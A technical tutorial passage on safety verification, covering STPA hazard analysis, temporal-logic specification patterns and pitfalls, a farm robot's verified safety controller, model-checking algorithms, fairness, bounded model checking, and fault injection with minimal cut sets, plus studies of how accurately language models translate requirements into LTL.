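| Category | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| not given | someone comes near and stays, and the controller never turns the lamp off | G(near → F(off ∨ ¬near)) |
| given wrongly | the controller commands the robot to drive with someone in the red zone | G ¬(drive ∧ red) |
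| wrong time or order | the controller turns the lamp off only after someone has entered the red zone | G((near ∧ ¬red) → (¬red W off)) |
| stopped too soon | the controller stops holding the lamp off while someone is still near | G((off ∧ near) → (off W ¬near)) |
| applied too long | the controller keeps the lamp off for good after everyone has left, so the plants go untreated | G(¬near → F(near ∨ ¬off)) |

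The "wrong time or order" and "stopped too soon" formulas together rule out the original hazard, assuming that people pass through the yellow zone before they reach the red one and that the lamp is dark whenever the controller holds it off. In that case, the lamp goes off before or as the person enters the red zone and stays off until the person has left.

The "wrong time or order" formula constrains the person as well as the robot, so someone who runs at the robot can violate it however good the controller is. Engineers therefore usually require the controller to act within a deadline after detection. Somebody has to choose that deadline, and the handbook's brake example leaves the number of seconds "TBD". A requirement with a deadline covers both the "not given" and "too late" cases.

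Leveson and Thomas say their categories provably cover every way a command can be unsafe, but an analyst using them can still miss some of the contexts that make a command unsafe. In a multi-agent system, the context has to include the other agents. During the AWS outage, writing a DNS plan was dangerous only because another Enactor had applied a newer plan since the check. An analyst who considered only a single Enactor's variables would have missed that context.

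Leveson and Thomas also advise keeping an unsafe control action in the analysis even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The lamp requirements therefore still apply, although the farm robot also has bumpers and emergency-stop buttons.

### Four common patterns

Most hazard formulas follow a few reusable shapes, known as specification patterns.

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
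|---|---|---|
| absence | G ¬p | a car's computer never commands a shift to park while the car is moving |
| precedence | ¬p W q | a care robot does not hand over a medicine until a nurse has confirmed the dose |
| response | G(p → F q) | when a resident calls, a care robot eventually comes to the room |
| bounded response | G(p → F≤k q) | when a farm robot detects an untrained person in the yellow zone, it turns its lamp off within two time units |

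The car example adapts an unsafe control action from Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*.

Precedence needs the weak "until". In the crossing model, A[¬crossing₁ U cleared₁] was false because vehicle 1 may never become cleared. But a vehicle that never gets clearance and never enters has done nothing wrong, and ¬crossing₁ W cleared₁ does hold on every path. The formula still covers only the first round, because after the first clearance it places no condition on later crossings. To cover every round, one writes

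G(away₁ → (¬crossing₁ W cleared₁)).

The medicine example has the same weakness, since one confirmed dose would satisfy the formula for the rest of the patient's stay.

Bounded response uses the formula F≤k q, which means "q holds now or within the next k steps". For example, F≤2 q is q ∨ X q ∨ X X q. The deadline makes bounded response a safety property, but the bound counts steps of the model, which may not correspond to seconds. If agents move one at a time, the other agents can take all k steps before the responsible agent gets a turn.

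### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

When a formula is too strong, it fails, and the counterexample may reveal the mistake. It is harder to notice that a formula is too weak, because the formula holds, the tool reports success, and nobody has a reason to look again.

One cause is that an "if … then" statement counts as true in logic whenever its trigger is false. Suppose the farm model mistakenly omits the move that takes a person from the green zone to the yellow one. Then "near" is false in every reachable state, and G(near → F(off ∨ ¬near)) holds even for a controller that cannot turn the lamp off. Logicians call this vacuous truth. It is present if the checker finds that EF near is false or, in LTL, that G ¬near holds. A more general check replaces the part after the arrow with "false" and runs the formula again. If the formula still holds, that part did not affect the original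 result.

Deadlocks can cause a similar problem, because a tool that considers only infinite paths ignores any path that gets stuck, along with any hazard on it. Adam and colleagues separately verified that their farm model has no deadlock, to increase confidence in the model.

A trigger can also occur and still leave out the cases that matter. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, give an example from a requirement that allows manual override except under two special conditions, here e and h. The language model GPT 5-mini translated it as

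G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that someone has selected an automatic mode and p that manual override is permitted. When e or h holds, the trigger is false, so the formula is satisfied even if the system permits override. The formula thus fails to forbid the one thing the requirement rules out. Asking whether the trigger can occur would not expose this error, because it can. A better check is to write down the forbidden case, with e and p both true, and see whether the formula rejects it. This one doesn't, and it needs the addition G((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

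A missing "until" can make a lasting duty momentary. Take the requirement that after someone presses the stop button, the robot stands still until a worker releases it. A hasty translation is

G(press → X still).

Now consider a path on which someone presses the button, the robot stands still for one step, and then it drives off without a release. The formula holds on this path because the robot was still at the next step. The intended formula is

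G(press → X(still W release)),

which fails here because the robot moves before any release. The strong operator U would go wrong in the other direction. If no worker ever comes, a robot that correctly stands still forever would violate still U release.

The easiest way to check for such errors is to evaluate the formula by hand on a few short paths, including one that should pass, one that should fail, and one on which the awaited event never happens. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline so that people without training in logic can inspect it.

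The last error is to write a set of formulas that a system can satisfy without doing its job. Vehicles that never leave "away" satisfy G ¬(crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂). A farm robot that never drives and always holds its lamp off satisfies every formula in the STPA table except "applied too long", which fails once nobody comes near again. An analyst who had considered only harm to people would have left that formula out.

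One remedy is to pair each safety formula with a formula stating that the agent can do its job, such as EF crossing₁, or that it eventually crosses whenever it is waiting, such as G(waiting₁ → F crossing₁). The second kind is usually checked under a fairness assumption.

It also helps to run the complete set of formulas against deliberately bad agents, including one that does nothing and one that ignores its sensors. If a bad agent passes every formula, the set is missing a formula. The first aircraft formula would have failed this test, since an agent that ignored every alert satisfied it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to judge language-model agents. Its "safe success rate" counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and satisfied the safety formula.

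### The farm robot's safety controller

The farm robot's developers, Adam and colleagues, first used PRISM to compute the probability that a person is in the red zone while the robot changes rows. They modelled the person, the robot and its detector as three state machines that advance on a common clock. The average detector in their model recognises a person with probability 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone, and the best one does so with probability 0.99 in both.

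Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. The average detector reduced the risk by a factor of about 10 and the best one by a factor of about 100. People who knew about the danger were safer, but awareness alone didn't make the risk acceptable. These results gave the designers a reason to invest in the detector rather than rely on warnings, although the probabilities for people's behaviour and the detector were assumptions.

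The controller that acts on the detector's reports is the subject of Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (RAS stands for robots and autonomous systems). They used HAZOP and a risk assessment to derive five requirements:

| Requirement | Person detected | Zone | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | trained | green | sound an alert |
| R2 | untrained | green | sound an alert and slow down |
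| R3 | trained | yellow | sound an alert and slow down |
| R4 | untrained | yellow | turn off the lamp and stop |
| R5 | either | red | turn off the lamp and stop |

Each action must follow within two time units of the detection, so every row is a bounded response. If d₄ stands for "an untrained person detected in the yellow zone", R4 in the notation above would be

G(d₄ → (F≤2 off ∧ F≤2 stop)).

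The researchers wrote the requirements in tock-CSP, a language for processes that communicate and share a clock, rather than in LTL. The specification is a process that accepts a detection, allows the required actions in either order, and does not let time pass the deadline until they are complete. The controller model has one part that distributes detections and three that manage the lamp, the speed and the alert. The FDR checker tested whether the specification permits every timed sequence of events that the controller can produce, assuming that at least one time unit passes between detections. All five requirements held. Separate checks confirmed that the controller cannot deadlock and always responds to the same detection in the same way. All the checks together took a few seconds.

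Adam and colleagues say in their abstract that the workflow helps to identify design problems early, but they describe no such problem. Every check passed, so the checker produced no counterexamples. The study therefore shows that the method can confirm a small design, but not how well it finds faults. The later aircraft study provides better evidence of fault-finding, because the checker exposed an error in a working program.

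All five requirements take effect only once the robot has detected someone, but the original hazard was that the robot detects a worker too late. A controller that never accepted a detection would pass the comparison with the specification, because the specification allows time to pass without one. The deadline is two abstract time units, and whether that is soon enough depends on how long a unit lasts. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers the distance from 3.6 to 3 metres in less than half a second. The table also does not state when the lamp may come back on, which an STPA analyst would raise under "stopped too soon".

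Evidence about late detection has to come from testing the detector itself. In indoor tests it classified 94 per cent of cases correctly, which Adam and colleagues compare with a threshold of 70 per cent from their earlier study. The comparison is loose because the earlier model used the probability of recognising a person at a given distance in one clock tick. That probability can differ a lot from accuracy on a set of test images, especially at night among plants.

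The workflow continues after the robot leaves the laboratory. Engineers write the requirements in structured English in a tool called FRET, which translates them into formal specifications for monitors. Another tool, OGMA, generates the monitors' C code, which runs alongside the robot's software. When a monitor detects a violation, the system can stop the robot, raise an alert or switch to a safe state. Operators are meant to use near misses to update the models and requirements. The researchers tried the robot in a plant tunnel with simulated light treatment, but they give no figures on what the monitors caught. A monitor that relies on the same detector as the robot would also miss anyone the detector missed.

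At that stage, monitors that warn before a violation were still future work. The team now also uses such monitors, according to *How agricultural robots can revolutionise sustainable farming*, a Science Norway opinion piece about the university's robots. These monitors estimate whether the robot is approaching a state in which it may soon be unable to keep a safety rule.

### Formulas written by language models

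Few engineers can write temporal logic, so researchers have asked language models to do it. In a widely quoted result from the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o was given no examples, and 96.1 per cent of its output was syntactically valid but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Dantas and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in verifying language-model agents.

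These figures are weak evidence of how well current models write temporal logic, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the benchmark uses PDDL, a language for describing planning problems through their objects, starting state and goal. For LTL, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models get the syntax right more than 90 per cent of the time but often get the meaning wrong. They give no comparable rate for meaning.

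In a newer study, Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from seven software documents, with two worked examples in each prompt, and repeated every request five times in separate sessions. They judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand, accepting any that captured the requirement. On a single attempt, the share of correct formulas ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 81 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 at 75 per cent. With five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements, but someone still has to identify which one is correct.

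The sample is small and all six models date from 2025, so the ranking matters less than the kinds of mistakes. Only two of the recorded errors concerned syntax, so a program that checks only whether formulas are well formed would have missed nearly all of them. In 32 cases the formula omitted part of the requirement, in 29 a basic proposition was badly formulated, and in 18 a temporal operator was missing. In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement, the silent kind of error described above.

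Long requirements were not necessarily the hardest. All six models succeeded every time on a long one that described repeated attempts until one of several stopping conditions occurred, because its wording already resembled a formula. They succeeded in only 17 per cent of attempts on the override requirement. Another requirement allowed only the user who had started a call to talk, and everyone else could only listen. The models often covered the speaker and left out the listeners, or the reverse, and succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts. This is a single example, but requirements that give different agents different permissions are common in multi-agent systems.

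Published success rates for translating sentences into formulas depend heavily on the test. For short formulas with abstract placeholders, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that a system that first breaks the sentence into parts matched the reference formula exactly in 94.5 to 96.7 per cent of cases. Exact matching rejects correct formulas that differ only in form, so *LTLGuard* (2026) counts a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one. But an ambiguous sentence may have several defensible translations, and only someone who knows the system being specified can choose between them.

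Repeating the request is a poor substitute for that judgement. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model in Newcomb and Ochoa's test but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Agreement between attempts would not show that a formula was correct either, since the models repeatedly made the same mistake about the override requirement. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a separate review of 34 peer-reviewed studies, found that researchers often handle such errors by returning counterexamples to the model for repair or by having a person check the result. Counterexamples help when a formula is too strong, but a formula that is too weak may produce none, so a person still has to test it on forbidden paths and bad agents.

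## How a model checker finds a path to a hazard

Given the model and the formula, the model checker searches for a path to the hazard, which for the crossing means any path from (away, away) to (crossing, crossing). This model has only 16 states, so a reader can follow the search on paper, and a tool takes the same steps on much larger models.

Checkers for CTL usually work backwards from the hazard. Checkers for LTL combine the model with a small automaton that recognises violations, and bounded model checkers use a logic solver to look for a violating path of a given length. These searches differ in how much computing time and memory they need, and in what an engineer may conclude when a search finds no violation.

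### Backwards from the hazard

The 1986 algorithm by Clarke and colleagues labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there. It starts with the simplest parts, so the parts an operator applies to are already labelled when the algorithm reaches that operator. The hazard formula EF(crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂) is short for E[true U (crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂)]. The algorithm marks the states where vehicle 1 is crossing, then those where vehicle 2 is, then the single state where both are. It handles the temporal operator by starting a set with that single state, adding every state that has a move into the set, and repeating this until a round adds nothing.

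| Round | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (crossing, crossing) | 1 |
| 1 | (cleared, crossing), (crossing, cleared) | 3 |
| 2 | (cleared, cleared) | 4 |
| 3 | (waiting, cleared), (cleared, waiting) | 6 |
| 4 | (waiting, waiting), (away, cleared), (cleared, away) | 9 |
| 5 | (away, waiting), (waiting, away) | 11 |
| 6 | (away, away), (waiting, crossing), (crossing, waiting) | 14 |
| 7 | (away, crossing), (crossing, away) | 16 |

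Round 2 adds only one state. A waiting vehicle cannot become cleared while the other is in the crossing. The state (waiting, crossing) therefore cannot lead to (cleared, crossing) in one move, and is not added.

The start state enters in round 6, so the formula is true there and the hazard can occur. A state's round number is also the smallest number of moves from that state to the hazard, so the shortest hazardous path has six moves. The checker constructs one by starting at (away, away) and always moving to a state from the previous round:

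(away, away) → (waiting, away) → (waiting, waiting) → (cleared, waiting) → (cleared, cleared) → (crossing, cleared) → (crossing, crossing).

Both vehicles wait, both are cleared, and both enter. Once vehicle 1 drives in, vehicle 2's clearance is out of date, but no rule withdraws it. The delayed Enactor in the AWS outage had the same problem.

The search ends with all 16 states in the set, so the hazard remains possible whatever has happened so far. The round in which a state is added shows how far it is from the hazard. The state (waiting, crossing) is as far away as the start is, even though one vehicle is in the crossing and another is at its edge, because vehicle 2 has to leave and come back before the hazard can occur.

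For nested formulas, the checker runs the same search more than once. To check AG EF(away₁ ∧ away₂), it first finds every state from which both vehicles can get back to "away", then looks for a reachable state outside that set. In the crossing model, the set contains all 16 states, so the formula holds.

The running time is proportional to

length of the formula × (number of states + number of moves).

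Counting operators and operands, the hazard formula has length 5, so checking the crossing takes about 5 × (16 + 30) = 230 elementary steps, up to a constant factor. In 1986 Clarke and colleagues could check several hundred states in seconds, and expected the method to be useful up to a few thousand. In *Bounded Model Checking* (2003), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues put the limit for early tools that listed states one by one at a few million states. Checking time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and each added agent multiplies the number of global states.

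If the rounds end without including the start state, no path of any length leads from the start to the hazard. This proof covers the whole model, even though the model has infinitely many paths.

For a plain hazard, a tool can also search forwards, generating states as it reaches them and stopping at the first hazardous one. This avoids work on states that the system never enters. The search order affects the counterexample. A breadth-first search, which visits all states one move away, then all states two moves away and so on, also finds a path of six moves. A depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up, may return a longer one. If it always tries vehicle 1's move first, its counterexample has ten moves, and vehicle 1 crosses once safely before the hazard arises.

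### Repairing the rule

A possible fix for the hazard in the counterexample is to close the gap between the check and the entry by having a waiting vehicle do both in a single move. This gives the nine-state model used earlier to compare interleaved and simultaneous moves.

The backward search now stops immediately. The system could reach (crossing, crossing) in one move only if one vehicle entered while the other was already in the crossing, which the rule forbids. The set never grows beyond the hazard, so the system can reach only the other eight states.

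As before, the result applies to real vehicles only if something like a signal box makes the check and the entry a single indivisible step, so the repair adds this as a requirement for the signal box.

Published algorithms can depend on the same kind of assumption. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms* (2025) cites an earlier check by the same researchers of Szymanski's flag algorithm for mutual exclusion. They found that the algorithm fails when reads and writes of a shared memory cell are not indivisible, so that one program can read the cell while another is still writing to it.

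### Searching with an automaton

A repair that prevents collisions may still leave a vehicle waiting forever. The requirement for vehicle 1 is

G(waiting₁ → F crossing₁).

An LTL formula describes whole paths, so checkers for LTL use a different technique, which Vardi explains in *Alternating Automata and Program Verification*. The checker translates the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton, which reads a path one state at a time and accepts exactly the paths that violate the requirement. A Büchi automaton has a finite number of states, some marked as accepting, and it accepts an infinite path if it can read the path while visiting an accepting state infinitely often.

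Here the negation is F(waiting₁ ∧ G ¬crossing₁): at some point vehicle 1 is waiting, and it never crosses from then on. An automaton with two states is enough:

- *Watching* is the starting state. The automaton can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a state in which vehicle 1 is waiting, it may instead switch to *stuck*.
- *Stuck* is the accepting state. The automaton stays there as long as vehicle 1 is not crossing. If vehicle 1 does cross, this attempt to read the path fails.

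Switching at a given step amounts to guessing that vehicle 1's endless wait has begun. The automaton accepts a path if at least one such guess is correct.

The checker then runs the model and the automaton side by side. Each state of this product pairs a model state with an automaton state, so there are at most 9 × 2 = 18 pairs. Since the product is finite, a path that visits *stuck* infinitely often must repeatedly visit some pair containing it. The checker therefore looks for a pair with an accepting state that is reachable from the start and lies on a loop. A nested depth-first search does this while visiting each pair at most twice.

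The repaired crossing has such a loop. After the opening move (away, away) → (waiting, away), the system repeats

(waiting, away) → (waiting, waiting) → (waiting, crossing) → (waiting, away)

forever. Vehicle 2 keeps crossing and vehicle 1 never gets in. A counterexample to a liveness property in a finite model can always take this form, a finite opening followed by a loop, and people call it a lasso for its shape.

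The same method finds the original hazard without special attention to loops. The automaton for F(crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂) enters its accepting state when it reads the hazard and stays there whatever follows. Every state of the model has a move out, so any path to the hazard can continue until it repeats a state. The tool only needs to report the path up to the hazard.

The time for an LTL check is proportional to

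size of the model × 2^(c × length of the formula),

where c is a constant. The exponential comes from the automaton, which may need a separate state for every combination of obligations still open. Vardi regards this as reasonable because specifications are usually short, and the example above needed just two automaton states. Negating the formula before translating it also matters. A tool that built the automaton for the requirement itself and then reversed what it accepts could pay for a second exponential.

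When the product has no reachable accepting loop, every infinite path of the model satisfies the formula. As with the backward search, this conclusion does not depend on a limit on path length.

### Weak and strong fairness

In the loop just found, vehicle 1 has two chances to enter in every round, but vehicle 2 moves instead each time. Only a suitable fairness assumption can rule this out.

A move is enabled in a state if the rules allow it there. *Justness* (2019) defines the two usual fairness assumptions, weak and strong, by the paths they exclude. Weak fairness excludes paths on which a move is enabled in every state but never happens. Engineers apply this from any point on a path, so a move that becomes enabled and stays enabled must eventually happen. Strong fairness also excludes paths on which a move is enabled infinitely often but never happens.

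| State on the loop | Can vehicle 1 enter? | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| (waiting, away) | yes | vehicle 2 starts to wait |
| (waiting, waiting) | yes | vehicle 2 enters |
| (waiting, crossing) | no | vehicle 2 leaves |

Vehicle 1's entry is never continuously enabled, because vehicle 2 blocks it once in every round. Weak fairness therefore does not require vehicle 1 to enter, and the counterexample is still valid. Under strong fairness, vehicle 1 must eventually enter, because its entry is enabled again in every round. This rules out the counterexample, and there are no others, because if vehicle 1 waits forever, only vehicle 2 can move, and it can only repeat these same three states.

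LTL can express both assumptions. Let e₁ stand for waiting₁ ∧ ¬crossing₂, which is true exactly when vehicle 1 can enter:

- weak fairness: F G e₁ → G F crossing₁
- strong fairness: G F e₁ → G F crossing₁

On the loop, F G e₁ is false, so the weak condition holds and the loop counts as fair. The strong condition excludes the loop because G F e₁ is true and G F crossing₁ is false. To check the requirement under strong fairness, the engineer checks the formula "if the strong condition holds, then the requirement holds", which needs a larger automaton than the requirement alone.

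CTL cannot express this, so Clarke and colleagues changed the search. To find a fair path on which vehicle 1 never crosses, the checker first deletes every state in which vehicle 1 is crossing. It then looks for strongly connected components, sets of states in which every state can reach every other. The three states of the loop form one such component. Weak fairness allows a path to stay there, because the component includes a state in which vehicle 1 cannot move. For strong fairness, the checker must also delete the states in which vehicle 1 could enter, since a fair path that never enters can visit them only finitely often. Only (waiting, crossing) is left, and it has no move back to itself, so no fair counterexample exists. The 1986 program handled weak fairness, and its running time also grew in proportion to the number of fairness conditions. Its developers described how to add strong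 fairness but had not needed it.

Checking the alternating bit protocol, a method for sending messages over an unreliable channel, did require fairness conditions. The sender repeats each message until it receives an acknowledgement, and a control bit lets the receiver recognise repeats. The model had 251 states. All three requirements on delivery failed at first, because the channel could lose or garble every copy of a message forever. They held once the checker considered only fair paths. In the printed run, however, the fairness conditions required the sender to get ready to send a new message infinitely often and the receiver to accept one infinitely often. Those conditions already assume that messages keep getting through. Beyond that, the check shows that sending and receiving alternate and that the receiver gets the bit that the sender sent.

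*Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) repeats an argument that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair, so properties proved by assuming fairness may not hold in a real system. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) adds that weak fairness can stop being sufficient when a modeller divides an action into smaller steps. This is a problem because dividing actions is a standard way to expose hazards.

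The same literature proposes a weaker assumption called justness. Roughly, if a move is possible, eventually either it occurs or some component it needs takes part in another move. If entering the crossing needs the signal box, vehicle 2's entry uses the signal box too, so justness does not rule out the loop. This seems right for a signal box that keeps serving the same vehicle.

A better solution for the crossing is to change the signal box so that it records whose turn it is. When both vehicles are waiting, only the one whose turn it is may enter, and each entry gives the turn to the other vehicle. The model now has 9 × 2 = 18 states. Vehicle 2 can enter at most once while vehicle 1 is waiting, and vehicle 1 enters by the fifth move at the latest. The requirement then holds on every path without a fairness assumption, as it did for the two-process example by Clarke and colleagues. The proof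 still assumes that the path continues, so it does not cover a vehicle that breaks down in the crossing.

### Asking a solver for a path of length k

Both searches above keep track of the states they have visited. Bounded model checking instead describes a path of fixed length as one logical formula. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for true and false values for the variables that make the formula true, or proves that none exist. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced the method as an alternative to binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which encode large sets of states compactly but can still exhaust memory.

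For a hazard and a path of k moves, the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ)).

I(s₀) means that s₀ is a starting state, T(s, t) that the system can move from s to t, and bad(s) that s is hazardous. Any solution is a path that begins in a starting state, takes only moves the system can make, and includes a hazardous state.

In the original crossing, two bits are enough for each vehicle's position: 00 for away, 01 for waiting, 10 for cleared and 11 for crossing. A global state takes four bits and a path of six moves has seven states, so the formula for k = 6 has 28 variables before the tool adds any of its own. The tool starts with k = 0 and increases it. The solver finds no solution up to k = 5. At k = 6 it can return

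0000, 0100, 0101, 1001, 1010, 1110, 1111,

which is the path that the backward search found. Since the tool tries shorter paths first, its first counterexample is as short as possible.

A counterexample to a liveness property needs a loop here too, so the tool adds two conditions. The last state must equal an earlier one, so that the part between them can repeat, and this repetition must violate the requirement. In the repaired crossing, the solver first finds such a path at k = 4, with one move for vehicle 1 to start waiting and three for the loop.

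The formula grows in proportion to k, to the length of the requirement and to the size of the model's description, which can be much smaller than the model's number of states. Solving it can still take time exponential in the number of variables. In experiments surveyed by Biere and colleagues in 2003, the method typically outperformed BDDs up to about 60 to 80 steps. Solvers have improved since, so those figures show only that the advantage depended on a small k.

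### What a bounded search leaves open

If the solver finds nothing, the model has no counterexample up to length k, but it may have a longer one. An engineer who stopped at k = 5 on the original crossing would miss the hazard, which is one move further on. Real hazards can take many more moves to reach. In the AWS outage, the clean-up deleted only plans far older than its own. If "far older" is modelled as at least 50 versions older, and producing each plan takes at least one move, a search to depth 40 cannot reveal the problem.

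A bounded search that finds no violation proves there is none if k reaches a completeness threshold, a length within which any violation must appear. For a hazard, the threshold is the number of moves needed to reach the farthest reachable state by a shortest path. The repaired crossing can reach 1 state within zero moves, 3 within one, 6 within two and all 8 within three, so finding no hazard at k = 3 proves that it never occurs. In the original model, the threshold is 6, and the hazard is the last state to appear.

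Finding the threshold can be as hard as the original problem. A tool may instead compute the length of the longest path from the start that repeats no state. This is a safe bound, because a shortest path never repeats a state, but it can be larger than necessary. In the repaired crossing it is 6, when 3 would be enough. Counters can make the bound very large, since an agent that counts to a million may need a million steps before its behaviour repeats.

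In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues give a threshold for any LTL formula, using the product of the system model and an automaton for the formula's negation. A shortest counterexample must reach an accepting state in this product and then return to it. Its length is therefore at most the longest shortest path from the start to any state, plus the longest shortest path between any two states. This threshold can be exponential in the number of state variables, and solving can take time exponential in the bound k, so a complete bounded check can take doubly exponential time. The automaton search takes singly exponential time in the number of state variables.

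The paper attributes the difference to memory. Suppose a path splits in two and rejoins, n times in succession. An ordinary search visits each state at most twice, while a solver may in the worst case consider all 2ⁿ routes. The paper reports that making a solver record the states it had visited slowed it down in practice. Some systems are too shallow for the problem to arise. The paper cites a set of hardware components, about a quarter of which had a diameter below 20.

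In *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (2006), Biere, Heljanko and colleagues improved the formulas used in bounded model checking and added a check for when the tool can stop. In their experiments, the method was very competitive at finding errors, but BDD-based tools still tended to be better at proving complex properties.

Induction can sometimes provide a proof without any threshold. *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) presents k-induction as a way to complete a bounded search. The solver has to establish that

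- the first k states of every path from the start are safe, and
- whenever k safe states follow one another anywhere in the model, every possible next state is also safe.

For the repaired crossing, k = 1 is enough, because no move from any state leads to the hazard. Another repair needs a larger k. It keeps the position "cleared", but a waiting vehicle can become cleared only if the other is neither cleared nor crossing. The hazard is again unreachable, and the backward search stops after four states. Induction with k = 1 fails, however, because (cleared, crossing) is a safe state with a move into the hazard. The system can never reach that state from the start, but the second condition also covers unreachable states. Induction with k = 2 fails because the safe sequence (cleared, cleared) → (cleared, crossing) can also lead to the hazard. With k = 3 it succeeds, because no move leads into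 (cleared, cleared), so no sequence of three safe states can lead directly to the hazard.

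## From one hazardous path to the set of causes

The counterexample for the crossing shows one way for both vehicles to end up inside. An engineer who works from that path alone may block it without removing the hazard. In the counterexample, both vehicles are waiting at the same time before either is cleared, so a plausible repair lets a vehicle start waiting only if the other is not already waiting. The next check still finds the hazard, because vehicle 1 can wait and be cleared, vehicle 2 can then do the same, and both can drive in. A hazard analysis must cover all the paths to the hazard, or at least identify what they have in common.

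### What the hazardous paths share

On a shortest hazardous path, each vehicle starts waiting, becomes cleared and enters, in that order. The six moves can therefore interleave in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways. Twelve of these lead to the hazard. The rules forbid the other eight, because one vehicle would become cleared while the other is in the crossing.

A tool can list the twelve paths by blocking. Each time the solver returns a path, the tool adds a condition that excludes exactly that sequence of states and runs the solver again. The thirteenth run finds no further path of six moves. But the vehicles can also cross safely a few times before they meet, so there are longer paths to the hazard. No path first reaches it after seven, eight or nine moves, but 96 do after ten, and the paths can be arbitrarily long. Blocking one path at a time therefore never finishes, and nearly every path it returns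 is a repetition.

It is more useful to group paths by the events they share. In all twelve orderings,

- vehicle 1 is cleared before vehicle 2 enters, and
- vehicle 2 is cleared before vehicle 1 enters.

Everything varies except each vehicle's own fixed order and what follows from these two conditions. The repair above failed because both vehicles wait at the same time in only eight of the twelve.

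A shared feature could be a coincidence, so the engineer should test it by forbidding it and searching again. Here the two conditions together mean that both vehicles are cleared at some moment. If the engineer deletes the state (cleared, cleared), the backward search finds only the hazard and the two states just before it, and stops without reaching the start. Every hazardous path, however long, therefore passes through (cleared, cleared). Not every path through that state is hazardous, because vehicle 1 may enter and leave before vehicle 2 moves. The rule used earlier to illustrate k-induction, which refuses clearance while the other vehicle is cleared or crossing, removes this shared condition and therefore the hazard.

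In a larger model, the hazard may have several unrelated causes. To find them, the engineer takes one hazardous path, works out which of its events matter, forbids that combination of events and searches again. Any hazardous path that remains has a different cause, so the engineer repeats these steps until the checker proves that none is left. The forbidden combination must not be too broad. For example, forbidding vehicle 1 to enter at all would also end the search, but it would not show which events cause the hazard.

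### Adding faults to the model

So far both vehicles have followed their rules and all the equipment has worked. Fault injection adds moves that represent failures. A lost message disappears from the channel before the receiver gets it. A sensor with a stale reading keeps its old value after the world has changed. A stuck actuator stays where it is whatever the command. The modeller gives each fault a variable that switches its moves on, and decides whether the fault is permanent or can end.

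The checker then checks again whether the hazard is reachable, this time with different faults switched on. A set of faults that makes the hazard reachable is a cut set. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* (2015) calls a cut set minimal if none of its proper subsets is a cut set. Safety engineers often draw the result as a fault tree. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) describes a fault tree as a diagram that connects combinations of faults through logical gates to the undesired event at the top.

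This analysis is useless for the original crossing because the hazard is reachable without faults, so the only minimal cut set is the empty set. A model of the AWS outage that treats a delayed Enactor as normal would give the same result. Fault injection is informative only once the design is safe without faults.

### A case with two faults

Take the repaired crossing, in which a signal box admits one vehicle at a time. Suppose the box controls a barrier and opens it for a waiting vehicle only if two sources agree that the crossing is empty. One is a sensor in the road, and the other is a radio message that each vehicle sends on entering and on leaving. Three things can go wrong:

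- m: a message about entering is lost.
- s: the sensor goes on reporting "empty" after a vehicle has driven in.
- b: the barrier sticks open, and waiting vehicles drive through.

| Faults switched on | Can both vehicles be in the crossing? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| m only | no, because the sensor still detects the first vehicle |
| s only | no, because the box still receives the message |
| m and s | yes |
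| b, alone or with others | yes |

When m and s both occur, vehicle 1 drives in, its message is lost and the sensor still reports an empty crossing, so the box opens the barrier when vehicle 2 arrives. Five of the eight combinations are cut sets, but only {b} and {m, s} are minimal. Because {b} is a single point of failure, the designers should deal with the barrier before they improve the sensor.

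How reassuring the pair is depends on how likely the two faults are to occur together, and estimating that likelihood requires a model with probabilities. It also depends on whether the sensor and the radio receiver share a power supply, which the table does not show. If they do, one power failure may disable both, and the pair is effectively a single point of failure. The checker can find this only if the model includes the power supply.

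The causes also depend on the hazard. Losing a message about *leaving* cannot cause a collision here, but it can make the box treat the crossing as occupied forever, so no vehicle gets in. For the hazard "a waiting vehicle never crosses", that one lost message is a minimal cut set.

Instead of trying every combination, a tool can switch on all the faults, search for a hazardous path and collect the faults that occur on it. Suppose these are b and s. The tool drops s and finds that the hazard is still reachable, then drops b as well and finds that it isn't, so {b} is minimal. It then excludes every combination containing b and searches again, which leads to {m, s}, and a last search finds nothing more. That takes seven searches, only one fewer than the full table, but with 95 faults there are 2⁹⁵ combinations, about 4 × 10²⁸. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* compares several strategies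 for automating the procedure.

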